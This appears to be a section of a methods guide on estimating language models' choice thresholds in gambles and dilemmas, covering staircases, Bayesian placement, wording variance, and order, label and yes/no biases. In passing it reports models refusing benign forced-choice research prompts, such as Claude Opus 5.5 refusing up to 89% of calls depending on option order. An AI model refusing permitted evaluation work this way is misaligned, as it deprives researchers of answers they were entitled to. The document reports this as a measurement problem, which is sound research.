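Suppose the model takes 12, 11 and 10 tokens, gambles at 9, takes 10 and 9, gambles at 8, takes 9, gambles at 8 and 9, and then takes 10. The reversals are at 9, 10, 8, 9, 8 and 10, which average 9.

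The staircase settles around the 50% point because that is the only level where moves up and down are equally likely. Above it, the model usually takes the sure payment, so the level falls, and below it, the model usually gambles, so the level rises.

A two-down one-up staircase lowers the payment only after two sure choices in a row, and raises it after any gamble. If p is the probability of a sure choice, the level goes down with probability p² and up with probability 1 − p². These probabilities are equal when p² = 0.5, so the staircase settles where p is about 70.7%. With α = 9 and s = 1, that is a payment of about 9.88 tokens. The mirror-image rule, which raises the payment only after two gambles in a row, settles at 29.3%, or about 8.12 tokens. Running both staircases gives the transition width as well as the threshold, because the two levels are about 1.76 × s apart. These figures are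 approximate and are most accurate when the steps are small compared with s.

In a two-option task with a right answer, a simple staircase drifts toward stimuli that the observer can't tell apart, because it targets 50% correct, which is chance performance, as *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) notes. A weighted staircase can target a higher accuracy by using different sizes for steps up and steps down. For a target of 75% correct, each step up is three times as large as each step down, because at the target there are three right answers for every wrong one. A staircase for a language model answering factual questions needs the same adjustment.

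Two studies of people illustrate complete staircase procedures. In *Structural Brain Predictors of Visual Attention Gradient Modulated by Trait Anxiety* (2026), the contrast of a target fell after three right answers in a row and rose after every wrong one. The steps started at 8 decibels and shrank after every two reversals until they reached 1 decibel. The threshold was the average of the last six reversals in a block of 50 trials. *Perceptual learning in contour detection transfer across changes in contour path* (2024) also required three right answers in a row, which sets the threshold at 79.4% correct, the value of p for which p³ = 0.5. Each staircase ended after 15 reversals or 100 trials, and the researchers discarded the first seven reversals.

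### Bayesian placement

Bayesian methods use all the previous answers to choose the next level, whereas a staircase uses only the last few. The software starts with a large set of possible curves, one for each combination of threshold, transition width and lapse rates, and gives each curve a starting probability. For each level it could test next, it calculates how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the curve on average. It tests the level with the largest average reduction, updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and repeats until the uncertainty is small enough or the budget runs out.

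The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, in bits. The quantity to maximize is the expected information gain of a question at level x:

EIG(x) = E[H(before the answer) − H(after the answer)]

E is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose, for example, that s is 1 and the threshold is either 8 or 10 tokens with equal probability, so the entropy is 1 bit. At 9 tokens, the model takes the sure payment 73% of the time if its threshold is 8 and 27% of the time if it is 10. Either answer moves the odds from 50:50 to 73:27, which leaves 0.84 bits, a gain of 0.16. At 12 tokens, the model takes the sure payment 98% of the time if its threshold is 8 and 88% of the time if it is 10. The answer is nearly always the same, so the gain is only 0.03 bits. The software therefore asks at 9 tokens.

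QUEST+ and psi-marginal are the best-known current methods of this kind. QUEST+ tries to reduce uncertainty about all the parameters together. Psi-marginal lets the experimenter name the parameters of interest and averages over the rest, so it doesn't use trials to estimate a lapse rate the experimenter doesn't need. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a simulated psychometric task. Both methods estimated the threshold and slope about equally well, but QUEST+ was worse at estimating the guess and lapse rates.

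Standard Bayesian methods look only one question ahead and repeat the calculation before every trial. Huang and colleagues instead train a neural network in advance, on simulated experiments, to choose the next question almost instantly. This speed matters more when a person is waiting for the next question than when a reasoning model takes many seconds to give each answer.

Bayesian placement also works for preferences. *TestBED* (2026), an open toolkit for designing such experiments, includes a task in which a person chooses between money now and a larger amount later. The software picks the immediate amount and the delay for each of 20 questions, and estimates the person's discount rate and the noise in their choices.

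### When adaptive placement pays for a language model

Experimenters use adaptive placement with people mainly because people tire, learn during the experiment and have limited patience. None of these reasons applies to a model that gets each question in a fresh context. An experimenter can also send all 550 queries of a fixed ladder at once, while a staircase requires each answer before the next question.

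The standard error formula for a fixed ladder can be rewritten in terms of the total number of queries N as √(s·R/N), where R is the range the ladder covers, or 11 tokens in the example. If the experimenter could ask every question exactly at the threshold, the standard error would be 2s/√N. With s = 1, reaching a standard error of 0.14 tokens takes 550 queries on the fixed ladder and 200 with perfect placement. No real method can match perfect placement, because the experimenter doesn't know the threshold at the start and needs questions on both sides of it to estimate s.

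In general, the saving is at most a factor of R/(4s), so it grows as the ladder gets wider and the transition narrower. With s = 0.25, it could be 11. Adaptive placement is therefore worth considering when:

- the threshold could be anywhere in a very wide range, such as an exchange rate between goods that nobody has measured
- each answer is expensive, because the model reasons at length or carries out a whole task before choosing
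- the experimenter needs hundreds of thresholds, in which case one staircase per wording can run in parallel

When a question is short and answering it takes little compute, a fixed ladder is simpler than a staircase. It can also show whether the model's choices reverse further along the ladder, which a staircase can't do because it asks nearly all its questions close to one crossing point. A good compromise is to run a coarse ladder with a few repeats first, then put most of the queries where the choices change.

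As of December 2026, little or no published work seems to use a staircase, QUEST+ or psi-marginal to find a language model's threshold. The closest work is *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), which chooses benchmark questions adaptively to estimate a model's ability. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) addresses a related problem, finding the smallest change to an image that alters a model's response. *EconEvals* (2025) fixed the levels in advance but put them where they would be most informative. For each interest rate from 1% to 20%, it offered four later payments close to the one at which a chooser with that rate would switch.

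### When the model switches all at once

The standard error formula assumes that the model's choices shift gradually as the sure payment increases. Mikaelson and colleagues found that in most frontier models the choice curves are now close to a step. For example, a model might take the sure payment 0 times out of 50 at 9 tokens and 50 times out of 50 at 10.

Maximum likelihood can't produce an estimate of s from these answers. With α = 9.5 and s = 0.1, the probability of exactly this result is 51%. With s = 0.05, it is more than 99%, and it keeps rising as s shrinks. The software therefore makes the curve steeper until it reaches some internal limit, then prints a huge slope, a warning or both. These answers can only give an upper limit on s, which is about 0.13 at the 95% level.

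The threshold can't be estimated precisely either. If s is small enough, a curve with α = 9.1 fits the answers as well as one with α = 9.9, so the experimenter knows only that the threshold is between 9 and 10. Running 5,000 repeats instead of 50 lowers the upper limit on s, but doesn't narrow the range for α unless a few exceptions turn up.

The most effective way to deal with this is to add levels inside the gap. An abrupt switch is easy to find by bisection. The experimenter asks at 9.5 tokens, then at 9.25 or 9.75 depending on the answer, and so on, repeating each question a few times in case of a stray answer. Seven steps reduce a gap of one token to less than 0.01 tokens.

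If fractions of a token sound odd, the experimenter can multiply everything by ten and offer 90 to 100 sure tokens against a 50% chance of 200. But this raises the stakes. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average payout of a dollar gamble from 10 dollars to 10 million, four frontier models became more cautious. Zhang's theory predicts a steeper curve when payoffs go up. An experimenter who rescales should also run the original coarse ladder at the new scale to check that the model still switches in the same place.

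A finer ladder also makes the fitted threshold easier to interpret. If a risk-neutral chooser always takes the sure payment in a tie, its fitted threshold is 9.5 on a ladder with one-token steps and 9.95 on a ladder with steps of a tenth of a token, even though it follows the same rule on both.

If the model answers directly and its logits are available, the experimenter can use the logits instead of repeated trials. Suppose the logit difference in favor of the sure payment is −6 at 9 tokens and +3 at 10. A straight line between these points crosses zero at about 9.67 tokens. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* uses logits in this way, and many of its images are close to the decision boundary.

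When nobody can collect more data, the threshold should be reported with an interval that reflects its uncertainty. One good method is the profile likelihood. For each candidate value of α, the software finds the best-fitting s and compares the result with the best fit overall. The 95% interval contains every α whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best. With this method, Mikaelson and colleagues report a certainty equivalent of 9.50 for GPT-5.6, with an interval from 9.02 to 9.98, which covers nearly the whole gap between tested levels. GLM-5.2 has the same certainty equivalent, but its interval runs only from 9.35 to 9.65. It switches more gradually, so its mixed answers at the levels around the threshold help to locate it.

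The point estimate of 9.50 comes from a penalized fit. Mikaelson and colleagues subtract a small penalty for large coefficients from the log-likelihood, which keeps the slope finite and puts the threshold near the middle of the gap. This is a sensible convention, but the slope then depends on the size of the penalty, so it shouldn't appear in a table as a property of the model.

Comparisons between two abrupt thresholds need the same care. For GPT-5.6, Mikaelson and colleagues report no difference in threshold between playing for plain tokens and playing for tokens that earn the model computing power, with a bootstrap interval from −0.18 to 0.16. A bootstrap simulates datasets from the observed choice rates, so when the choices at almost every level are unanimous, the simulated thresholds barely move. But each threshold could be anywhere between 9 and 10, so the true difference could be almost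 a full token in either direction. Their charts also shade a band of one token around zero to mark the resolution of the ladder, and for abrupt models this band is a better guide to the uncertainty.

Other studies don't estimate a slope. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (2024) treats a switch between two rows of a list as a pair of inequalities, so it gives a model's risk attitude as a range. *EconEvals* fits a step function. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) uses the area under the choice curve. For the gamble, this is the lowest level plus the sum of the share of gambles at each level times the width of the ladder that level covers. The counts in the worked example give 9.01, very close to the logistic fit, and the abrupt model gets 9.5. If a model never switches, the method still returns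 a number, but it is just one end of the ladder.

### Why repeats can't replace wordings

A standard error of 0.14 tokens describes the threshold for one exact prompt and leaves out any differences between wordings. Suppose the thresholds of all reasonable wordings have a standard deviation of σ, and the experimenter spreads n trials per level evenly over W of them. The standard error of the average threshold is then approximately

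SE ≈ √(σ²/W + s·Δ/n)

With σ = 0.9, s = 1, Δ = 1 and n = 50, all three of these designs use 550 queries:

| Wordings | Repeats per wording at each level | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.19 |

Even with 5,000 repeats per level, a single wording would leave a standard error of 0.90. If every query costs the same, the best design uses as many wordings as the experimenter can write that still pose the same choice. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote 37 variants that change the form of the prompt and 31 that add a sentence.

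The value of 0.9 is an assumption, and it is high for the newest models. Claude Opus 5's thresholds covered a range of 0.86 tokens across the 37 changes of form, after the researchers excluded the most extreme fifth. If the thresholds are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.35. Even with that smaller value, a threshold estimated from 50 repeats of one wording with s = 1 would have a standard error of about 0.37, more than twice the 0.14 from the repeats alone. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the range was 0.004 tokens, so one wording is nearly as good as many. Finding out which case applies requires trying several wordings.

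Pooling trials from many wordings can make a decisive model look hesitant. Suppose a model switches abruptly in every wording, at 8.2 tokens in one, 9.1 in another and 10.3 in a third. At 9 tokens it always takes the sure payment in some wordings and always gambles in others, so the pooled share might be near 50%. If the switch points vary across wordings with σ = 0.9, the pooled answers look like a smooth curve with s of about 0.5. The slope of that curve measures how much the switch point varies between wordings and can't show how decisive the model is.

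The solution is to give each wording its own threshold in the fit, with one shared transition width, so the log-odds for wording j become (x − α_j)/s. Similarly, when Mikaelson and colleagues measure how gradually a model switches, they include a separate term for the order of the options, so that a preference for the first option doesn't look like a gradual transition. To estimate the error, a bootstrap should redraw whole wordings, with all their answers, instead of individual answers.

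### When to report no threshold

Fitting software returns a value of α for almost any set of answers, even when the answers show no threshold. It's best to set the rules for discarding results before looking at the data, because a strange result is often interesting too. In Mikaelson and colleagues' token game, the largest shift was 4.13 tokens. It came when Qwen3-8B decided for another AI and the tokens determined how strongly developers would steer that AI toward helpfulness. The researchers discarded this result because the model's choices switched back and forth along the ladder.

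With 50 repeats per level, small reversals between neighboring levels will sometimes occur by chance. Mikaelson and colleagues count a reversal only if the share of sure choices falls from one level to the next by more than 5 percentage points and by more than 2.25 standard errors. With 50 repeats and shares near one half, this means a drop of more than about 22 points. Six of the newer models' 147 results failed this rule or the related ones below, compared with 16 for the older models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found larger failures when models chose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. For most of the models, including several reasoning models, the fitted choices didn't follow the expected pattern at all. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required a larger premium for a longer delay.

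A curve that never crosses 50% has no measured threshold. In another of Mikaelson and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B took the sure payment at every level of the ladder. A logistic fit would extrapolate to a number below the lowest level, but the data support only a bound, such as the "<1.0" in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*. Mikaelson and colleagues exclude such results from their averages. For their baseline gambles, they also require the interval around the threshold to be no wider than a quarter of the ladder.

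A high lapse rate makes the threshold ambiguous because it moves the 50% point away from α, and analysts could report either one. With γ = 0 and λ = 0.3, the gap is about 0.92 × s. The easiest way to measure lapses is to add levels where only one choice makes sense, such as 0 and 20 sure tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues drop a result if the model gets the extreme levels wrong. There's no agreed limit on the lapse rate, but the cap of 0.06 that Wichmann and Hill used in their fits is a reasonable place to start. The check needs enough repeats, because a model that makes no mistakes in 50 trials could still have a true lapse rate of almost 6%.

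Refusals are harder to handle because the missing answers might not resemble the others. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* counted the answer "it depends" as half a choice for each option, which did no harm because it made up only 0.15% of responses. When refusals are more common, an experimenter can count them all as sure choices, then count them all as gambles, and see how far the threshold moves. For a model with α = 9 and s = 1 that refuses equally often at every level, a 10% refusal rate puts the threshold between 8.78 and 9.22. At 33%, the range is 7.92 to 10.08, which is too wide to be of much use, and from 50% upward there may be no crossing.

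Mikaelson and colleagues had to leave Claude Opus 5.5 out of their analysis for this reason. It refused every call on some versions of the token game, and up to 33% of calls on one set of gambles with no story attached. Claude Opus 5 had refused none of its 17,750 calls. The refusals seemed to depend more on the wording than on the choice. In a question about how many decisions an AI may make without human review, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when it described the sure option first.

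## Separating the choice from answer order, labels and wording

The refusals of Claude Opus 5.5 depended heavily on which option came first, and so can the choices of models that do answer. A forced choice records what the model favours mixed with its reaction to the form of the question. Four features of the form can pull on an answer:

- Position: the model leans toward whichever option comes first, or last.
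- Label: it leans toward a letter or number, such as A, whatever that stands for.
- Word: it leans toward a particular answer word, such as "no".
- Verdict: it leans toward affirming whatever the question proposes, in any words or letters.

Answer order can have a very large effect on a model's choices. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), models chose the better of two texts. Across 27 runs, the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11%, for GPT-3.5 comparing film summaries, to 92%, for Llama 3.1 70B comparing product descriptions. The effect can also vary between runs of the same comparison. GPT-3.5 picked the first film summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another on the same day.

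*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that the letter attached to an option usually affects a model's choice more than the option's position does. It also cites evidence that 43 models favoured the letter A even after researchers randomized the order of the options. Telling the model that the order is random doesn't remove the effect.

### Flip pairs

A flip pair is two prompts that pose the same choice and differ in one feature of form. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, builds a large study on such pairs. For the gamble, let p₊ be the probability that the model takes the sure payment when the prompt lists it first, and p₋ the probability when the prompt lists it second. Then

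z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The sum z estimates the model's stance, its lean toward the sure payment, from −1 (always gambles) to +1 (always takes the payment). The difference b estimates its bias, here toward the first position.

| p₊ | p₋ | z | b | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 | Leans toward the sure payment and toward the first option |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
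| 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 | Always takes the first option |

The last two models have the same z and the same average, 50%, and differ only in b. The calculation works only if the software records which option the model chose, not which letter it wrote.

One flip pair can't separate the effects of two features that change together. If A always labels the first option, a bias toward the label A and a bias toward the first position produce identical answers. Separating them takes four prompts, one for each combination of the sure payment's position (first or second) and label (A or B).

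The size of b also depends on the level. At 2 tokens nearly every model gambles in both orders, so b is close to zero however strong the pull. Huang's two-parameter fit corrects for this:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here σ is the logistic function, θ is how strongly the model favours the option, m is the pull in the same units as θ, and s is the transition width. On the ladder of sure payments, θ is x − α, so m is in tokens. A model with a threshold of 10 tokens and an order pull of 2 tokens switches to the sure payment at 8 tokens when that option comes first and at 12 when it comes second.

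### How averaging can hide an order pull

The usual remedy for order effects is to ask the question equally often both ways and average the answers, as the *Utility Engineering* study of model preferences (2025) does. Like pooling answers across wordings, this can make a decisive model look hesitant. Take the model just described, with α = 10 and m = 2, and let s be 0.5:

| Sure payment | Taken when listed first | Taken when listed second | Average |
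|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12% | 0% | 6% |
| 8 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 9 | 88% | 0.2% | 44% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| 11 | 99.8% | 12% | 56% |
| 12 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 13 | 100% | 88% | 94% |

The choice curve for each order alone is close to a step. At 10 tokens, the model takes whichever option comes first 98% of the time. Averaged over the two orders, however, its choices look like indifference, rising only from 44% at 9 tokens to 56% at 11. A single logistic curve fitted to these averages on a ladder from 5 to 15 tokens has the right threshold, 10, but a transition width of about 1.3 instead of 0.5.

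Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derived how much the averaging reduces the slope. Let D be the probability of choosing the first option minus the probability of choosing the second at the threshold, where the two options are equally good. In the notation used here, D = tanh(m/2s). Averaging multiplies the slope of the log-odds at the threshold by 1 − D². A model that picks the first of two equal options 90% of the time has D = 0.8 and keeps 36% of its slope. The model in the table has D = 0.96 and keeps 7%.

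Liu and colleagues' data come from LLM judges, models that pick the better of two answers. Researchers often weight judges by sensitivity, which is how steeply their choices respond to a difference in quality. When shown each pair of answers in both orders, one judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose whichever came first in more than 99% of cases. It ranked 17th of 18 for sensitivity in a fit that ignored order. For the 15 judges whose slopes could be compared, Liu and colleagues estimated the order pull on one set of questions and the loss of slope on another. The observed slope ratios closely matched the predicted 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 between their logarithms.

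Averaging over label assignments can also hide label bias in questions about values. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas, with 20 draws for each assignment of labels to options. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B on all 20 draws under both assignments, so it chose each option exactly half the time. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels swapped and chose the same option 93% of the time.

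Won and colleagues call an item position-locked if the model's most common letter is the same under both assignments. They recommend reporting the share of locked items beside any summary of how decisive a model is. An indifferent model would be locked on about 34% of items by chance, because each set of 20 draws has an 18% chance of a 10–10 tie, which doesn't count as a lock, and two sets without ties favor the same letter half the time. Opus 4.8 was locked on 61% of items, which is significantly more than chance. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 50%, which is not significantly more than chance, so it is unclear whether it was locked or indifferent.

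The lock depended on how the researchers reached the model:

| Model | Through the usual client | Through the raw API | With reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | no reading | 22% |

The usual client for the Claude models was Anthropic's command-line program. For DeepSeek it was a general agent program that left little room for reasoning, and DeepSeek would have shown no leaning on any of the 18 dilemmas if it had been measured only through that program.

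On a ladder, the same check also gives a rough estimate of the pull toward the first option. The model in the table picks the first option in both orders at 9, 10 and 11 tokens, but at 8 and 12 its pick changes position when the order is reversed. If the pull is worth m tokens, the range where the model picks the first option in both orders is 2m wide.

### When the average still finds the threshold

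In the logistic model, the average of the two answer orders crosses 50% at the true threshold because σ(m/s) and σ(−m/s) add up to 1. This requires the two orders to have equal and opposite pulls, the same transition width, and the same number of answers. Averaging can give the right threshold even if it gives the wrong width, so it is adequate for someone who wants only α and has checked these conditions.

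When answer order has a large pull, small departures from equal widths or equal counts move the crossing a long way. Suppose the model switches at 8 tokens when the sure payment comes first and at 12 when it comes second. If s is 0.5 in the first order and 1 in the second, the average crosses 50% at 9.3 tokens instead of 10. If s is 0.5 in both orders but 60% of the usable answers come from prompts with the sure payment first, it crosses at 8.8. Counts can be unequal even in a correct design, since a model may refuse much more often in one order, as Opus 5.5 did.

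The ladder also has to extend past both switch points. A pull of 6 tokens would put them at 4 and 16, outside a ladder from 5 to 15, and the average would stay near 50% at every step.

Swapping the order of the options doesn't remove a bias that stays with one option. If the word "guaranteed" makes the model favor the sure payment by the equivalent of one token, the switch points in the two orders fall from 8 and 12 to 7 and 11, and their average falls from 10 to 9. Detecting this shift requires wording variants that describe the sure payment differently, because data from the two orders alone can't reveal it.

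Order bias also distorts the curves of human observers. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* explains that an observer who favours one interval has a different curve for each interval, and that the curve for the favoured interval overstates their sensitivity. In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, a biased decision rule moves the curves for the two presentation orders in opposite directions. *Does time ever fly or slow down?*, a paper on perceived duration, warns that the 50% point on a curve need not be the level at which two stimuli feel equal.

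### Putting the order pull in the fit

The alternative to averaging is to keep the order of every trial and estimate the pull along with the threshold. For the gamble, let o be +1 when the sure payment comes first and −1 when it comes second. The log-odds of taking it are

(x − α)/s + o · m/s

This is an ordinary logistic regression with two predictors, the level and the order. For the model in the table, the coefficient of x is 2, the coefficient of o is 4 and the intercept is −20, so s = 1/2, m = 4/2 = 2 and α = 20/2 = 10. The fit uses the same trials as the average and recovers all three numbers. Mikaelson and colleagues include an order term in their fits for the same purpose.

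The same term fits into the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn many paired comparisons into one scale. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) sets out the plain version, in which each item has a positive strength and beats another with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength. If u is the logarithm of strength, the probability that item i beats item j is σ(u_i − u_j). With an order term, it becomes σ(u_i − u_j + b) when i comes first and σ(u_i − u_j − b) when i comes second. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this kind of model over average win rates. This b is on the log-odds scale, so it corresponds to m/s, not to the difference b in a flip pair.

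*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for separating the order pull from the scores. The comparisons must connect all the items, and showing one pair in both orders is then enough. A design that shows each pair in only one order can also work if the comparisons form a suitable loop. For example, if a model compares X with Y, Y with Z and Z with X, and the first-named item always comes first, a pull toward first place shows up as a circle of preferences that no scores can explain. The paper also shows that, when there is an order pull, averaged answers generally don't fit any Bradley–Terry scale exactly.

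On four sets of judge data, Liu and colleagues found that adding the order term cut the prediction error on unseen questions, measured by log loss, by 14% to 23%. On one set, the fit without the term ranked Anthropic's old model claude-v1 above GPT-4, while the fit with it ranked GPT-4 first, as human voters did. Averaging over the two orders wasn't a full substitute. For the judge Llama-4-Scout, averaging gave an estimated sensitivity that was 54% of the estimate from the fit with an order term.

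How much order bias matters depends on what the experimenter wants to know. When both orders are used equally often, a small bias hardly shifts the positions on the scale, and the shift grows with the square of the bias. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports that, with randomized order, scores are almost the same whether the order term is the same for every feature or varies between them. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) found that GPT-6 Luna's probabilities matched human judgments less well than those of JEV, a commercial model built to return probabilities, but averaging over both orders removed the gap on pairs of survey answers.

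Another approach is to discard every item that the model decides by answer position. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, this changed the results by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42.4 at most. Discarding items suits a set of unrelated questions, but on a ladder it would remove the levels around the threshold, which the experiment needs.

An order term doesn't help when a model is fully locked, because the answers then contain almost no information about the level. Liu and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of zero for two of their judges even after the correction. The term also assumes that the order effect is equally strong at every level. This is easy to check by plotting the log-odds for each order separately, which should give two parallel lines.

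### Yes, no and the pull toward the affirmative verdict

A yes/no question such as "Would you accept this gamble?" is harder to balance than a choice between two listed options, because "yes" always means accepting. "Yes" also always comes first unless the experimenter varies the printed order.

Huang separated these effects using 20 established moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Varying the models' reasoning settings gave 23 configurations, which answered 1.35 million prompts, each in a fresh context at a temperature of 1. Most results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer two about a vet.

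Huang estimated each model's stance without two-option questions by having it rate the acceptability of a course of action and of its opposite on numerical scales, with 24 variations of scale and wording. The difference between the average ratings is θ, which runs from −1 to +1. The ratings varied much less with form than the yes/no answers did, with a spread of 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent forms, while some yes/no biases reached 0.9.

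The yes/no prompts asked either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" the rule-breaking course, with either "yes" or "no" printed first. A consistent model that says yes to one verb says no to the other. The bias for each printed order is the probability of endorsing the course under "approve" minus the probability of endorsing it under "oppose". Call it d_yes when "yes" comes first and d_no when "no" comes first. Then

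position pull = ½(d_yes − d_no)

word pull = ½(d_yes + d_no)

and the two add up to d_yes, which is the bias that an ordinary test with reversed questions would report. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, it was −0.91, close to the maximum. The model said no whether Huang asked if it approved or if it opposed. The word pull was −0.70 (toward "no") and the position pull was −0.21 (toward the last option). The exact sizes deserve some caution, because Sonnet 4.5 gave complete sets of readable answers in only 43% of cases.

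The word pull still combines the effect of the word "yes" with the effect of the affirmative verdict. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and varied the verb, which letter meant yes, and the printed order. A model with consistent views gives the affirmative answer half the time across these eight prompts. Huang calls any excess over half "verdict attachment" and puts it on a scale where +1 means always affirming.

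On the ordinary test, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked nearly unbiased, with an overall bias of −0.08 and a word pull of −0.03. But its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest of any configuration, so it gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time. The result held with other label pairs, including numerals and symbols. A balanced flip of yes/no questions misses this pull because it measures the word and the verdict together. A pull toward affirming and a pull away from the word "yes" can cancel, which may be what happened here. Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite profile, with a verdict attachment of only +0.04.

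The finding depends on the verbs, however. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with no value clearly different from zero. Word pull, which had been almost zero, became −0.29. Someone may neither approve nor oppose something, so the two verbs are imperfect opposites. "Would you take the gamble?" and "Would you take the sure payment?" come closer to true opposites when the model must choose one, but the experimenter should still try more than one phrasing.

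Reasoning changed the mix of pulls but didn't eliminate them. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22 as reasoning effort increased, while its overall bias stayed around −0.08. At maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nearly all of its position pull but kept its word pull. Requesting reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls.

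### What the two-parameter fit adds

An average bias near zero can mean that a model resists the pull, or that the questions were too easy for the pull to show. Huang's fit of m and s helps to tell these apart, because it uses how close each dilemma is to the model's tie, where θ is zero:

- GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had a word pull m of −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09, and 17 of the 18 dilemmas were near its tie. The pull had every chance to appear and didn't, although the interval still allows a modest one.
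- Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three dilemmas. Its fit shows sizeable pulls toward "no" and toward the first option, which its firm views on the other dilemmas conceal.
- Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort was so decisive, with s = 0.03, that the data put only loose limits on m.

Huang also tested the fit on ten new dilemmas. Using m and s from the original dilemmas, he predicted Claude Haiku 4.5's average bias on the new ones before decoding its binary answers. The predicted word pull was −0.44 and the observed pull was −0.49. For position, the prediction was −0.37 and the observed value was −0.32. But the predictions for single dilemmas were weak, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For position, reusing the old average would have been more accurate than using the fit. The fit is therefore more useful for describing a model's overall susceptibility than for correcting individual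 answers.

The width s in this fit is different from the sampling temperature. All the configurations ran at a temperature of 1, but their s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. Huang checked this on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, by comparing their answer frequencies with their logits. The answers implied a temperature of 0.90 for Qwen and 1.00 for Nemotron, while s was between 0.27 and 0.30 for both. Turning on reasoning roughly halved s. These results fit the formula s = T/k for models that answer directly, where T is the temperature and k is how fast the logit difference grows with the stance. Two models at the same temperature can have very different k, and therefore very different s.

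### Letting the model answer in its own words

Since letters and answer words cause much of the problem, Huang also tried a prompt without them. Huang described the dilemma, told the model it had to decide and asked it to say in its own words what it would do. A separate model then read the answer and recorded which course the first model chose, or that it made no clear commitment.

Two families of judge models read 23,035 answers from 21 configurations. Both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of them and agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. In the 22,471 cases where both recorded a choice, they never recorded opposite ones. All 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed to a choice. Swapping the order of the judge's own options changed none of 2,257 readings. The stances from free text had a median correlation of 0.87 with the numerical ratings.

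Using this method to measure thresholds requires a second model and more output, and the first text token no longer gives the probability of each choice. A description of a gamble and a sure payment also has to mention one before the other, so the experimenter still needs to test both orders. The method works best as a check on a few levels near the threshold, to see whether the letter labels have changed the point where the model switches from one choice to the other.

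### Whether to force the choice

All of these methods still push the model to decide, but the prompt could instead offer a third answer, such as "equal" or "depends". Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this on 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. They asked the models which of two values, such as truthfulness or privacy, matters more, and called the answers stated preferences. They also had the models choose between actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas, and called the values behind those choices revealed preferences. They then ranked 16 values using each kind of answer and compared the two rankings.

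When neutral answers were available, models chose them in 48% to 100% of the stated-preference trials. Allowing them only in those trials made the stated-preference rankings agree better with the forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When neutral answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

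Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forcing a choice makes weak or absent preferences look decisive. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports them, finding that position bias affects choices mostly when the two options are close in value. Near a tie, the form of the question can easily decide the answer. Forcing a choice can also hide an objection to the question. Through the raw API, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 10.3% of Won and colleagues' forced choices, often replying that a single letter would distort its judgment. A system prompt typical of an agent eliminated the refusals, so the same experiment run inside an agent would have produced an answer to every question and no sign of the objection.

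The drop in the correlation when both sides allow neutral answers is limited evidence that preferences are absent, because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so some rankings rested on very few choices. A model might also say "depends" because it learned to be tactful on moral questions. Forcing a choice is useful because an agent facing a gamble has to do something, and the evaluator often wants to know what it does. Forcing also gives an answer at every level, which a ladder needs, and makes models easier to compare.

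Adding a neutral option introduces further format effects. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social bias that included an option to abstain, rotating the options through every position. The overall abstention rate in one fixed rotation differed from the average across rotations by only 0.21 percentage points, but changing the options' positions switched the model between abstaining and answering on 7.8% of the questions.

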